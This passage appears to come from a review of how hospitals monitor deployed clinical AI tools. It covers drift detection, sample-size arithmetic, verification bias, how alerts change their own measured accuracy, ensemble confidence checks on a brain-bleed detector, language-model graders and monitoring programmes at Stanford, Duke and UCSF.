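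The documented examples come from general-purpose chatbots, mostly old ones, rather than hospital products. Zhang (2026) recalls in *Same Name, Moving Target* that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, and that its results on medical licensing questions also shifted. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbots' answers to 12 clinical scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Seven of Gemini's answers changed, as did five of Copilot's and four of ChatGPT's, some for the better and some for the worse. Some of these changes may not be due to updates, because a language model can give different answers to the same question on the same day. A fair comparison would put each question to the model several times on each date.

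A hospital can catch many updates by rerunning a fixed set of stored cases every week. If the answers change by more than their usual variation, the software must have changed, because the cases are the same. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends recording the exact version and reassessing the tool after any substantial update. Some hospitals may use a second AI model to grade the first, and that grader can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) suggests checking the grader against reference cases that clinicians have labelled. It also calls for clinicians to review new cases, because a grader that still does well on the old ones may do badly on current patients.

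### How a metric can move while the model stays the same

In the earlier example of 10,000 admissions, 500 patients had sepsis, and a model with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity had a positive predictive value of 24%. If the number of patients with sepsis halves to 250, the model flags 150 of them and 975 of the 9,750 patients without sepsis, so its positive predictive value falls to about 13% (150 of 1,125). Nurses will notice about twice as many false alarms for each true one and may conclude that the model has broken, although its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

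The same arithmetic can hide a real failure. If sepsis cases double to 1,000 while sensitivity drops to 45%, the model flags 450 patients with sepsis and 900 without. Its positive predictive value rises to 33%, even though the model now misses more than half of the cases. Hospitals should therefore always read positive predictive value alongside prevalence.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on which patients have the disease, though they don't depend on prevalence in this direct way. If a hospital starts to admit people earlier in an infection, when their vital signs are closer to normal, the same model will catch fewer of them. Changing the method of counting also affects both measures, as Tuttle and colleagues found when they switched from counting hospital stays to counting individual predictions.

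### Monitoring as a repeated test

Chance alone makes every metric rise and fall from month to month, so Dolin and colleagues propose treating monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests. Let M₀ be the tool's performance before launch, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that the hospital will tolerate. The null hypothesis is that performance has not fallen by more than this:

Null hypothesis: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

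Alternative: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The false-alarm rate is the chance that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is true. Power is the chance that the test raises an alarm when performance has fallen by a given amount. A hospital can also test against a fixed minimum, such as a sensitivity of 50%. This is easier to explain to a safety committee, but a very good tool could get much worse before the test raises an alarm.

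Tests on the input data use a different null hypothesis, that patients' characteristics have not changed. These tests are quick because they don't need ground-truth labels. But a large hospital has so much data that they can detect differences too small to matter, and even a large difference in the inputs doesn't prove that accuracy has changed. Researchers have tried such tests on stored patient data.

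Accuracy tests need confirmed cases, often more than a hospital has. Suppose sensitivity was 60% at launch (p₀) and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 50% (p₁), with a false-alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%. For a one-sided test, the standard formula for the number of confirmed cases is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 150 patients with sepsis. The table gives the result for this and two other falls.

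| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Time at 500 cases a year | Time at 50 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 37 | Under 1 month | 9 months |
| 60% to 50% | 150 | Under 4 months | 3 years |
| 60% to 55% | 600 | 14 months | 12 years |

The number of cases required rises with the inverse square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many cases. A small hospital could therefore detect a large fall but not a slow decline. A large hospital has the same difficulty with subgroups. If a tenth of its 500 sepsis patients speak little English, it needs three years to detect a fall in sensitivity to 50% in that group.

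These figures are optimistic. They assume the hospital knows the original 60% exactly, when in practice it has an estimate from an earlier sample. If that sample is the same size as the new one, the hospital needs about 305 cases in each. The formula also treats patients as independent, but an outbreak on one ward can produce a dozen similar cases that carry much less information than a dozen unrelated ones.

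Repeated testing further increases the number of cases needed. If a hospital tests one tool each month, using a separate test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if nothing changes. With 40 tools, it should expect 24 false alarms a year. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 12 tests, so each has a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. This keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm for each tool to at most 5%, but increases the cases needed for each test from 150 to about 290.

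A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is more efficient because it adds up small pieces of evidence instead of starting afresh each month. If a hospital wants to keep positive predictive value at 24%, the chart rises by 0.24 for every flagged patient who turns out not to have sepsis and falls by 0.76 for every one who does. These steps average zero while the value stays at 24%. If the value drops to 14%, the chart climbs by an average of 0.10 per flagged patient until it crosses a control limit and sets off an alarm. The method considers every possible starting date for the decline, so a good record two years ago can't cancel out a bad month. The hospital sets the limit to control false alarms over a whole period of use. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) held the chance of any false alarm to 10% over 4,000 patients in the simulations for *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms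 that induce feedback loops*.

When a monitoring chart raises an alarm, staff still have to find the cause. Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to follow the gap in AUC between men and women for the Bern model of circulatory failure, in 18-day periods. In early February 2026 the chart reached 0.231, just over its warning limit of 0.225, and then fell back. The brief rise could reflect a real problem that went away, or a few unusual patients in a short period.

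### Labels that arrive late, or only for some patients

All of these tests assume that the hospital knows who had the condition. With a 30-day readmission model, it has to wait at least a month to find out, and with cancer screening the wait is much longer. UK women attend breast screening every three years, so Kelly and colleagues followed them for 39 months to count the cancers that appeared between screens or at the next one. The sensitivity of Google's AI was 54% on that full count, but 91% when they counted only cancers found at the original screening. A hospital that calculated sensitivity soon after launch would get a figure close to 91%, mainly because it would not yet know about most of the missed cancers.

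Some faults appear sooner in figures that need no labels, such as recall rates. Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI silently at two London services in 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016. After about two weeks they found that it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The recall rate quickly showed that the threshold was badly set, but they could not have used it to tell whether the AI was missing more cancers. The mix of women also varied so much from week to week that a smaller drift would have been hard to see.

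For sepsis, the main difficulty is finding the cases the model missed. In the worked example, 200 of the 8,750 patients without an alert have sepsis, or about 2.3%. If staff review 1,000 of those charts at random, they can expect to find only about 23 cases. Hospitals therefore tend to rely on the cases doctors diagnosed anyway, but an alert affects whom doctors test. Suppose doctors recognise sepsis in all 300 flagged patients who have it, but in only half of the 200 the model missed. The records will contain 400 cases, 300 of them flagged, so the model's sensitivity will appear to be 75% when it is actually 60%. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Feng and colleagues trace the idea back to 1983, in work on diagnostic tests whose results determined who had a biopsy.

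Substitute labels can fill some of the gap. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results and early outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. These are cheaper, but they can also drift. If a hospital changes how it codes sepsis, perhaps because payment depends on the code, the model's apparent accuracy will change too. Dolin and colleagues also suggest choosing the most informative charts for human review, which could reduce the workload considerably if the statistical test accounts for how staff chose them.

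### How a useful alert lowers its own score

Suppose the hospital has perfect labels and the alert works. Doctors respond early enough to prevent sepsis in 40% of the 300 patients the model correctly flagged. Because those 120 patients do not develop sepsis, the hospital counts their alerts as false.

| | If nobody acts on the alert | If treatment prevents 120 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, developed sepsis | 300 | 180 |
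| Flagged, no sepsis | 950 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged, developed sepsis | 200 | 200 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 47% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 24% | 14% |

Measured sensitivity is 180 out of 380 (47%), and positive predictive value is 180 out of 1,250, although the model is the same in both columns. A hospital that had set up its test to detect a fall from 60% to 50% would probably raise an alarm within months, and might switch off an alert that was sparing 120 patients a year. The opposite error is also possible. If nurses grew tired of the alert and began to ignore it, the tool would help fewer patients, but measured sensitivity would rise back towards 60% and the tool would appear to be improving.

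Researchers call this effect performativity, meaning that a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Whether it raises or lowers measured accuracy depends on how the hospital defines a case and what clinicians do. If a case is defined as organ failure that early treatment can prevent, alerts that prompt treatment lower the model's measured accuracy. Alerts can raise it when the definition is based on cultures and antibiotics, like San Diego's. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If doctors give less intensive care to patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of those patients will die, and the model will look accurate because of the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging such models by their effect on decisions and patient outcomes as well as their accuracy.

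The usual response to falling accuracy is to retrain the model on recent data, which can be dangerous in this situation. For example, a group of patients might have a 30% risk of sepsis in a hospital where the alert fires at 20%. If early treatment prevents 40% of their cases, the new records will show a risk of 18%, and a model retrained on those records will put the group below the threshold. The alerts and the early treatment they prompted will then stop, and the risk will return to 30%. The more cases the alert helped prevent, the more the retrained model will underestimate these patients' risk. Dolin and colleagues list the same mechanism for readmissions, where extra care keeps patients out of hospital and the model then assigns them a lower risk.

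### Finding out what would have happened without the alert

Before paying for a remedy, a hospital may want to know whether its alert changes outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a procedure that answers this yes or no by intervening in a set number of cases. The answer can change as staff come to trust the tool or grow tired of it, so the hospital would have to repeat the procedure periodically.

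The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts for some patients, chosen at random. The model still scores them, but nobody sees the scores, and the patients receive ordinary care. Their outcomes show how accurate the model is when it hasn't influenced care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this group a hold-out set and notes that it can also supply clean data for retraining.

Withholding alerts puts patients at risk. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, the hospital needs 150 sepsis cases without alerts, which means withholding alerts from 30% of a year's admissions. If sensitivity is still 60%, the model would have correctly flagged 90 of those 150 patients, and treatment would have prevented sepsis in 36 of them. At a mortality of about 10%, similar to San Diego's, withholding the alerts could cause three or four deaths, so an ethics committee would have good reason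 to refuse the test.

But the calculation assumes a 40% benefit, and few hospitals have shown that their alert has any benefit. Withholding an unproven alert is much easier to defend, because the hospital would also learn whether it helps. Launch is a sensible time to do this, before staff rely on the tool. Running the tool silently gives the same information only if no other alert is influencing care. When Wong and colleagues compared the two versions of Epic's sepsis model, the hospitals ran the old version in the background while the new one sent alerts. This let them compare both versions on the same patients, but treatment prompted by the new version could still have changed the outcomes used to score both.

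Randomising the threshold puts fewer patients at risk. Suppose a tool normally alerts at a score of 50. The hospital could always alert above 60, never alert below 40, and decide at random in between. Doctors are least sure whether an alert helps patients in this middle range, so randomising their alerts is easier to justify. However, the results apply only to those patients, so this design will not detect whether the model has started to fail in patients who score 90.

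Feng and colleagues consider randomising treatment for everyone, with odds that favour the model's recommendation. The hospital then weights patients to correct for those odds. If one in ten high-risk patients goes without the extra treatment, each one counts ten times in the estimate of outcomes without it. The weights remove the bias, but a few patients with large weights can change the result a lot, so the hospital needs more cases. Weighting also requires that some patients at every level of risk go untreated. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that hospitals often give an intervention to everyone above a fixed score, which makes this weighting impossible. It proposes using data from randomised trials of the intervention instead. The untreated group in such a trial gives unbiased data on its own, and the method adds data from the treated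 group without bringing the bias back. Using a trial that the hospital has already run exposes no further patients to risk, although a trial from three years ago can't show drift since then.

A hospital can avoid randomisation by modelling the treatment decision. It uses its ordinary records to estimate each patient's chance of treatment, and weights the patients by that estimate. Feng and colleagues set out two conditions for this to work. First, the records must contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This is doubtful on a real ward, where a nurse may call the doctor because a patient's skin looks grey and never write it down. Second, some untreated patients must resemble the treated ones. Such patients become rarer as the tool improves, because clinicians who trust an accurate tool follow it nearly every time. The hospital also needs a period after launch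 to study how clinicians respond to the tool before it can begin this monitoring.

Feng and colleagues compared the options by simulating a model that predicts readmission, with follow-up appointments as the treatment, and making its accuracy drop after the 500th patient. Monitoring that ignored treatment raised the alarm fastest when the drop affected all patients, partly because treatment had already lowered positive predictive value at launch, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios. Randomised data sped up detection in some scenarios and slowed it in others.

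The most consistently successful method checked whether predicted risks were too extreme, given the treatment each patient had received. It needs neither randomisation nor a study period after launch, and it worked about as well on ordinary records as on randomised data. However, its result is harder to explain to clinicians than a fall in sensitivity, and it can raise an alarm over a small group of patients for whom the model was badly calibrated from the start. In the simulation, the records were assumed to contain every relevant reason for treatment, so the results on ordinary records are probably better than a hospital would get.

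## Tests of monitoring methods on stored patient data

Researchers can test a monitoring method on old scans and records for which they already know who had the condition. They hide the answers, run the method, and count the errors it catches and the false alarms it raises. This avoids the problem of missing labels and puts no patient at risk, but the warnings come too late to change those patients' care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development and concluded that simulations and drift-detection experiments can show which signals might matter, but cannot by themselves show that monitoring works in live care. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2024 review by Andersen and colleagues, called the evidence on specific methods sparse.

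### A second check on each brain scan

Vendors of most image readers that hospitals buy don't disclose the model's internal workings or training data, so a radiologist who sees "bleed" or "no bleed" can't tell a confident answer from a borderline one. The Ensemble Monitoring Model, developed at Stanford, estimates confidence by giving the same scan to five other models and counting how many agree with the product's answer. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested it on an FDA-cleared product that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans.

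They first trained the five submodels, which are neural networks with different designs, on a public set of 18,370 head scans, 41% of which showed a bleed. The product and the submodels then each classify every new scan as showing a bleed or not. The agreement score is the percentage of submodels that match the product. The score and the product's answer together determine which of three confidence groups the scan is in.

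| Confidence in the product's answer | If the answer is "bleed" | If the answer is "no bleed" | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | All 5 agree | All 5 agree | Proceed |
| Similar to usual | 3 or 4 agree | 1 to 4 agree | Take a closer look |
| Decreased | 0 to 2 agree | None agree | Set the answer aside and review the scan in full, or seek a second opinion |

The test set was 2,919 Stanford scans, of which 1,315 had a bleed. The product was wrong on 592 scans (20%), and the published counts imply that 532 of those errors were missed bleeds. It found 60% of the bleeds and was right on 96% of the scans without a bleed.

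All five submodels agreed with the product on 1,617 scans. The product was right on 91% of these, compared with 80% overall. It was wrong on the other 138, which the monitor had still placed in its highest confidence group. They made up 23% of all the product's errors and included 117 missed bleeds. Most involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. A radiologist who read those scans less carefully because of the monitor would be worse off than one with no monitor, a danger that Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't know whether the vendor trained its product on the same public scans as the submodels. If it did, the six models may make the same mistakes, and the submodels' agreement would be weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

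To see how the monitor would perform in different departments, the researchers resampled the scans so that 30%, 15% or 5% showed a bleed. They counted a false alarm whenever the monitor lowered confidence in a correct answer. They assumed that radiologists would correct every wrong answer the monitor flagged, so the accuracy gains below are upper limits.

| Scans with a bleed | "Bleed" answers: relative accuracy gain | "Bleed" answers: false alarms | "No bleed" answers: relative accuracy gain | "No bleed" answers: false alarms |
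|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The 38% gain is large because it starts from a low base. When only 5% of scans show a bleed, about 46% of the product's "bleed" answers are right, and reviewing the flagged ones raises that to about 63%. For "no bleed" answers, the researchers judged the balance favourable only when 30% of scans show a bleed. This is a problem for emergency departments, where a quick warning would be most useful, because only 6.5% of head scans in Stanford's department showed a bleed.

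However, comparing the two percentages treats an unneeded second look as equal to a missed bleed. In 10,000 scans at 5% prevalence, the product would miss about 200 bleeds. The published figures imply that low-confidence warnings would catch about 37 of these and prompt roughly 140 unneeded reviews, or nearly four for each bleed found. Many radiologists would accept that ratio. The other 165 or so missed bleeds would get no warning, which is a more serious weakness.

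Results also depend on the thresholds. When the researchers extended the low-confidence group for "no bleed" answers to include scans on which one or two submodels agreed with the product, unnecessary reviews increased. They had chosen the original thresholds after looking at the product's accuracy at each level of agreement, apparently on the same scans, which tends to make results look better than they would on new scans. A hospital with different patients would need to set its own thresholds.

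It would also need labelled scans to train submodels for each new task. Performance improved with more training data, up to between a quarter and a half of the 18,370 scans, and with more submodels, up to four or five. But when 5% of scans showed a bleed, small submodels trained on 918 scans did best, probably because the larger ones had adapted too closely to a training set in which 41% of scans did. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, add that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race. The hospital would therefore have to check the monitor for the same faults it checks for in the product.

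### Detecting drift without outcomes

Agreement scores might also reveal drift if a hospital tracked them weekly, but the Stanford test covered only single scans. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for drift directly in the records of 143,049 general-medicine patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks.

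The drift detector did not need outcomes from new patients. It tested whether a model's outputs for a newer group of patients differed from its outputs for a reference group by more than chance would explain. The researchers chose this detector because it did best on artificial shifts, created by adding noise to the data or swapping features. Real changes are rarely this simple, so the detector's results on known events at the hospitals are more informative.

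The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, the kind of change that Dolin and colleagues warn about. It did find shifts at another hospital when the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed. A monitoring team that watched only for new laboratory methods would have missed these shifts. The detector also found no shift between the COVID-19 period as a whole and earlier years, but a rolling 14-day window found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A model trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but one trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic hospitals.

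Some of these shifts coincided with lower accuracy in particular patient groups. AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after the changes in laboratory testing, and by 0.26 for patients with nervous-system disease after the BNP change. The published margins of error are small, but they come from retraining the model five times and don't include chance variation in small patient groups.

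El Arab and colleagues summarise a 2024 study of medical images by Kore and colleagues, in which clinically meaningful drift occurred without an obvious fall in overall performance. One possible reason is that performance falls only in a subgroup that nobody tracks. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of software that screens for diabetic eye disease. Its developer may validate it at many sites, but most of the hospitals that go on to use it may have poorer imaging. The original accuracy figure then no longer applies, and a hospital that doesn't record image quality can't see why.

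Subasri and colleagues also tested what to do after an alarm. Retraining the model when the detector found drift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and better than leaving the model alone during the pandemic. They report an AUC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model, which is hard to believe. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance, yet they also report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the model across diagnostic groups. The 0.44 may be a misprint. They also appear to have tuned the retraining settings on the same 18 months of data they used to measure the benefit, so even a corrected figure would probably be too high.

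This model never influenced the care of the patients in the records, so the test could not detect the main danger of retraining, which is that a model learns to underestimate the risk of patients its own alerts helped. Kim, Corbin and colleagues examined that problem in 2025 and, according to El Arab and colleagues, showed that monitoring that accounts for this feedback can prevent harmful retraining.

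*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) recreates such feedback in old records. Its models predicted laboratory test results, and an alert fired when a model made a prediction with high confidence. If a doctor skips the test after an alert, nobody learns the true result. The researchers therefore deleted the result wherever an alert would have fired, except in a random share of cases where they withheld the alert. They gave those cases extra weight to stand in for the deleted ones. Because they still had the full data, they could compare the corrected AUC with the true one over 1,000 runs of each setting.

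The researchers considered a simpler correction based on cases where doctors ignored the alert, but rejected it because doctors' reasons for ignoring an alert often don't appear in the record. When a hospital withholds alerts at random, it knows the exact probability that an alert will be withheld. The researchers also assumed that the hospital lost a label every time it sent an alert, although in practice doctors ignore some alerts.

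### What different monitoring designs catch

Before it can monitor anything, a hospital has to define failure. In their simulation of a readmission model, Feng and colleagues compared three definitions, and each would catch different faults. (Feng and two of the same colleagues returned to the subject in a 2025 review for the journal *NEJM AI*.)

The simplest definition of acceptable performance requires overall positive and negative predictive value to stay above set minimums. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition. Staff can easily understand this definition, but an overall figure can hide a serious failure in one group. Suppose a sepsis model flags 1,250 patients, 300 of them correctly, and 125 of the flagged patients speak little English. If positive predictive value in that group falls from 24% to 8%, the overall figure drops only from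 24% to 22.4%. A hospital with a minimum of 20% would get no alarm.

Setting a minimum for each subgroup would expose this failure if the hospital had defined that subgroup. The hospital would also need enough data to choose a sensible minimum for each one, which could delay the launch. As with monthly testing, this method must correct for running many tests, so each test needs data from more patients before it can raise an alarm.

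The strictest definition requires that predicted risks are not too extreme for any type of patient:

s × (predicted risk − true risk) ≤ δ

Here, s is +1 if the predicted risk is above 50% and −1 if it is below, and δ is the error the hospital will tolerate. With δ at 5 percentage points, a prediction of 70% fails if the true risk is 55%, and a prediction of 10% fails if the true risk is 20%. This definition is the most sensitive of the three to changes in the data, and it doesn't require a list of subgroups.

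However, it can miss overestimates of risk for uncommon conditions such as sepsis, where most predictions are below 50%. It would not flag a prediction of 40% for patients whose true risk is 10%, because the error is towards 50%. If the hospital alerts at 20%, all of those patients would trigger alerts, and nine in ten of the alerts would be false. A hospital concerned about alert fatigue would have to monitor positive predictive value as well, or move the 50% dividing line.

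The source of the data also affects which problems a monitoring design can detect. In ordinary records, treatment prompted by the model lowers measured positive predictive value, as in the earlier sepsis example, and makes negative predictive value look too high. The same monitoring system can therefore raise a false alarm about flagged patients and miss a real failure among unflagged ones. Randomising the treatment removes this bias but leaves some others on Feng and colleagues' list. For example, emergency doctors may be more willing to readmit a patient whom the model earlier rated as high-risk, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Staff may also run the tool only on difficult cases, or too early in a hospital stay.

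The statistical procedure then determines how much evidence triggers an alarm. A strict limit keeps false alarms rare but exposes more patients to a faulty model before anyone investigates. Feng and colleagues argue that speed deserves more weight in health care than in an ordinary validation study. By that standard, AUC is a poor choice because it is coarse and responds slowly.

### Language models as graders

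All these methods need labelled cases to train the monitor, set its thresholds or confirm an alarm. Language models can supply these labels with little extra work by extracting them from radiologists' existing reports. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rohren and colleagues that used ChatGPT in this way to monitor a tool for detecting brain bleeds. The study linked differences in false positives to the scanner's manufacturer and to image artifacts, findings that a hospital could act on.

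A grader's overall agreement with physicians can be a misleading measure of its usefulness. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI image reader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. To check the image reader, a language model labels the scans' reports, and it is right for 98% of scans with a bleed and 98% of scans without one. It finds 49 of the 50 bleeds but also labels 19 normal scans as bleeds. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the image reader flags about 44 of the 49 real bleeds and one of the 19 normal scans. Its measured sensitivity is then 45 out of 68, or 66%, instead of 90%, and the hospital may switch off a tool that is working well.

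If the grader and the image reader make related mistakes, the image reader can instead look more accurate than it is. For example, the grader might mistake an old bleed in the report for a new one, and the image reader might make the same mistake from the scan, so its false alarm would be counted as correct. The grader also repeats the radiologist's mistakes, because a bleed that the radiologist missed won't be in the report.

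Reading the grader's explanation is not a reliable check either. El Arab and colleagues cite a radiology study in which a reasoning model sometimes reasoned correctly but still gave the wrong conclusion. It is safer to have physicians check the labels, and they don't need to check all of them. In the example, a physician who rereads only the 68 reports labelled as bleeds will remove the 19 mistakes, and the measured sensitivity will return to 90%.

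## Monitoring programmes in working hospitals

A few academic health systems, including Stanford Health Care, Duke Health, UCSF and Vanderbilt, have built programmes to monitor the AI tools their clinicians use every day. A mostly Canadian group has also published PACS-AI, an open platform that runs and monitors AI tools that read medical images. Accounts of this work are useful guides to organising monitoring, but they are much weaker evidence that it protects patients, because most were written by the people who run the programmes and none compares monitored tools with similar unmonitored tools.

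### Stanford's framework

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, start from the rule that staff must take a specific action when a tool fails. Each monitoring plan therefore states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do. The measures cover whether the tool runs (system integrity), whether it is right (performance) and whether it helps (impact). OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the framework, lists the staff responsible for each type of measure and suggests monthly, quarterly or yearly reviews.

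| | What staff check | Who is responsible, according to OwnYourAI | Typical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Whether the tool finds its data and delivers its output on time | Engineers who run the software and data feeds | Repair a connection that another IT change has broken |
| Performance | Accuracy, positive predictive value, drift | Data scientists and clinical informaticists | Retrain the model or rewrite its instructions |
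| Impact | Whether clinicians use the tool and patients get the intended care | Business analysts and the department that owns the tool | Change the workflow or retire the tool |

Stanford's model for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, is a traditional risk model. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* describes the steps that follow a prediction. Staff ask the patient about symptoms, the primary care doctor is notified if there are any, the doctor refers the patient to a vascular clinic if appropriate, and the clinic schedules a test that compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. Patients can drop out at every step. If 20% of the remaining patients who need the test dropped out at each of the four steps, only 41% would reach it, however accurate the model was. OwnYourAI reports, without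 giving figures, that an impact review at Stanford found process measures below their thresholds, and that changes to the workflow then improved the rate at which patients were worked up.

The best-documented generative tool at Stanford is SCM Navigator, which picks out surgical patients who need a hospital physician to manage their other illnesses alongside the surgeon. According to *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the anaesthetist's notes and the medication list for each of the next day's operations, applies written criteria, and labels the case "Affirmative", "Maybe" or "Negative" with an explanation. A physician then records whether they expect to help manage the patient and can give a reason for saying no, and these answers make up most of the monitoring.

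The tool triaged 6,193 cases between September 2025 and February 2026 and flagged 1,582 of them. Physicians recorded an answer for 1,077 (17%) of the triaged cases. Measured against those answers, the tool had a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 74% and a positive predictive value of 58%.

The 94% sensitivity is probably too high. The published figures imply that physicians gave answers for about 31% of flagged cases but only 13% of unflagged cases, so the sample contains relatively few of the cases the tool missed. If the answered cases were typical of their groups, sensitivity across all 6,193 cases would be about 86% and specificity about 87%.

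The physicians' answers are also an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues reviewed old cases before launch and found that physicians had identified only 55% of eligible patients in routine work, with no false positives. If physicians still missed that many, a perfect tool would have a positive predictive value of 55% against their answers, close to the 58% observed. But physicians could now see the tool's recommendation before answering, which may have made them agree with it more often. The chart reviews support the concern that physicians missed eligible patients. Of 15 flagged patients whom physicians had rejected as not complex enough and never saw later, six clearly met the criteria.

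The reasons for disagreement were more useful than the percentages. Wang and colleagues attributed two of the 19 apparent misses to the language model and seven to gaps in the written criteria. Of the 203 apparent false alarms, 30 were patients who needed a level of care the physicians didn't cover, often planned intensive care, and 22 were patients of surgical teams the physicians didn't work with. A few extra rules might prevent the last three kinds of error, but a better language model would not.

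### Checking text, and paying for the checks

A free-text answer has no single correct label. *Trust but verify*, a conference talk (Keyes, 2025), explains how Stanford estimates the rate of invented content. Software splits an answer into separate claims, and a language model looks for support for each claim in the patient's notes. The share of claims without support is the estimated rate. This method checks only what an answer includes, so it can't detect omissions. In August 2025 the estimated rate was much higher for GPT-4o mini than for the other two models in the report, and the team recommended replacing GPT-4o mini. It had also done poorly in the tests for SCM Navigator, where it found 23% of eligible patients, compared with 91% for the model Stanford chose.

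Suppliers update and retire language models on their own schedule, so Stanford also keeps sets of clinician-labelled cases for its most important tasks. The team runs each new model on these cases before deciding whether to switch.

Labels are expensive because they take clinicians' time. Keyes said of the hourly rate for such work, "whatever number you're thinking of, it's too low." To limit this expense, Stanford asks clinicians for their judgments as they use the tool. This costs little but can leave large gaps in the labels, as SCM Navigator's 17% response rate shows. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost of monitoring are a challenge for health systems with limited resources.

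They also warn that departments in one hospital often have conflicting priorities and define success differently. *SmartAlert* (Liang, 2025) presents a Stanford tool of the same name as a way to reduce repetitive laboratory tests. The tool could easily cause such a conflict, since a finance department may count the tests avoided while a doctor on the ward counts the interruptions. According to *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a blog post by the software vendor Censinet, Stanford tracks how often clinicians accept or override the alert and asks for their comments.

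Agreeing on the action in advance can prevent some of these arguments. Censinet describes a Stanford tool that screens inpatients for hospice care. Clinicians answer each suggestion with a choice such as "Reach out to team" or "Not relevant", and if "Not relevant" responses pass a set threshold, Stanford adjusts or retires the tool. A clinic that likes the tool can still argue about the threshold, but only before seeing the results.

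### How the programmes choose their measures

Stanford's data scientists look for likely failures in a tool's logs and ask the governance team which ones matter most. *IMPACC Monitoring* explains how UCSF chose measures for its AI scribe, which drafts notes from conversations with patients. Staff collected measures from earlier studies, added others and sorted them into areas such as safety and equity. A panel of AI officers, informaticists, data scientists, clinicians and researchers then rated every measure from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility. Measures needed at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility to go forward. Smaller groups worked out which cases to sample, where to get the data and how to analyse them, and the full panel reviewed their work.

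This process helps avoid a list of measures that nobody has time to collect, but it can also exclude a serious risk because that risk is hard to measure. For example, checking whether a scribe leaves out symptoms may require comparing recordings with notes, and a panel could rate that check 9 for importance but 4 for feasibility. UCSF shares its final measures on request, but its public account gives no results from using them.

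Duke requires more evidence as more people use a tool. Clinicians can save a prompt in Scout, its record-search tool, and share it as a reusable task. Yeh and colleagues describe the requirements at each stage:

| Users of the saved task | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user checks every output |
| About 1–5, as a trial | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patient cases |
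| About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, with safety added to the criteria and a central review |
| All eligible users | Governance approval, then continuing automated fact-checks and audits by a language model |

Five cases is a very small sample, and a task that gave a faulty answer 30% of the time would still get through all five without a fault about 17% of the time. Yeh and colleagues describe the thresholds as pragmatic and say that nobody has independently validated them. By August 2026 only two of the 752 saved tasks had full approval. Saved tasks made up just 19% of Scout's use, so most of the time the main safeguard was still the clinician who read the answer and checked its citations.

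Cost can also affect what a tool checks. Scout's model charges were about $124,000 over 46 weeks, not including staff. Searching a patient's entire record cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day search. By July 2026, Duke had replaced the full search with one limited to two years. Yeh and colleagues report that costs fell, but they did not test whether answers began to miss older information.

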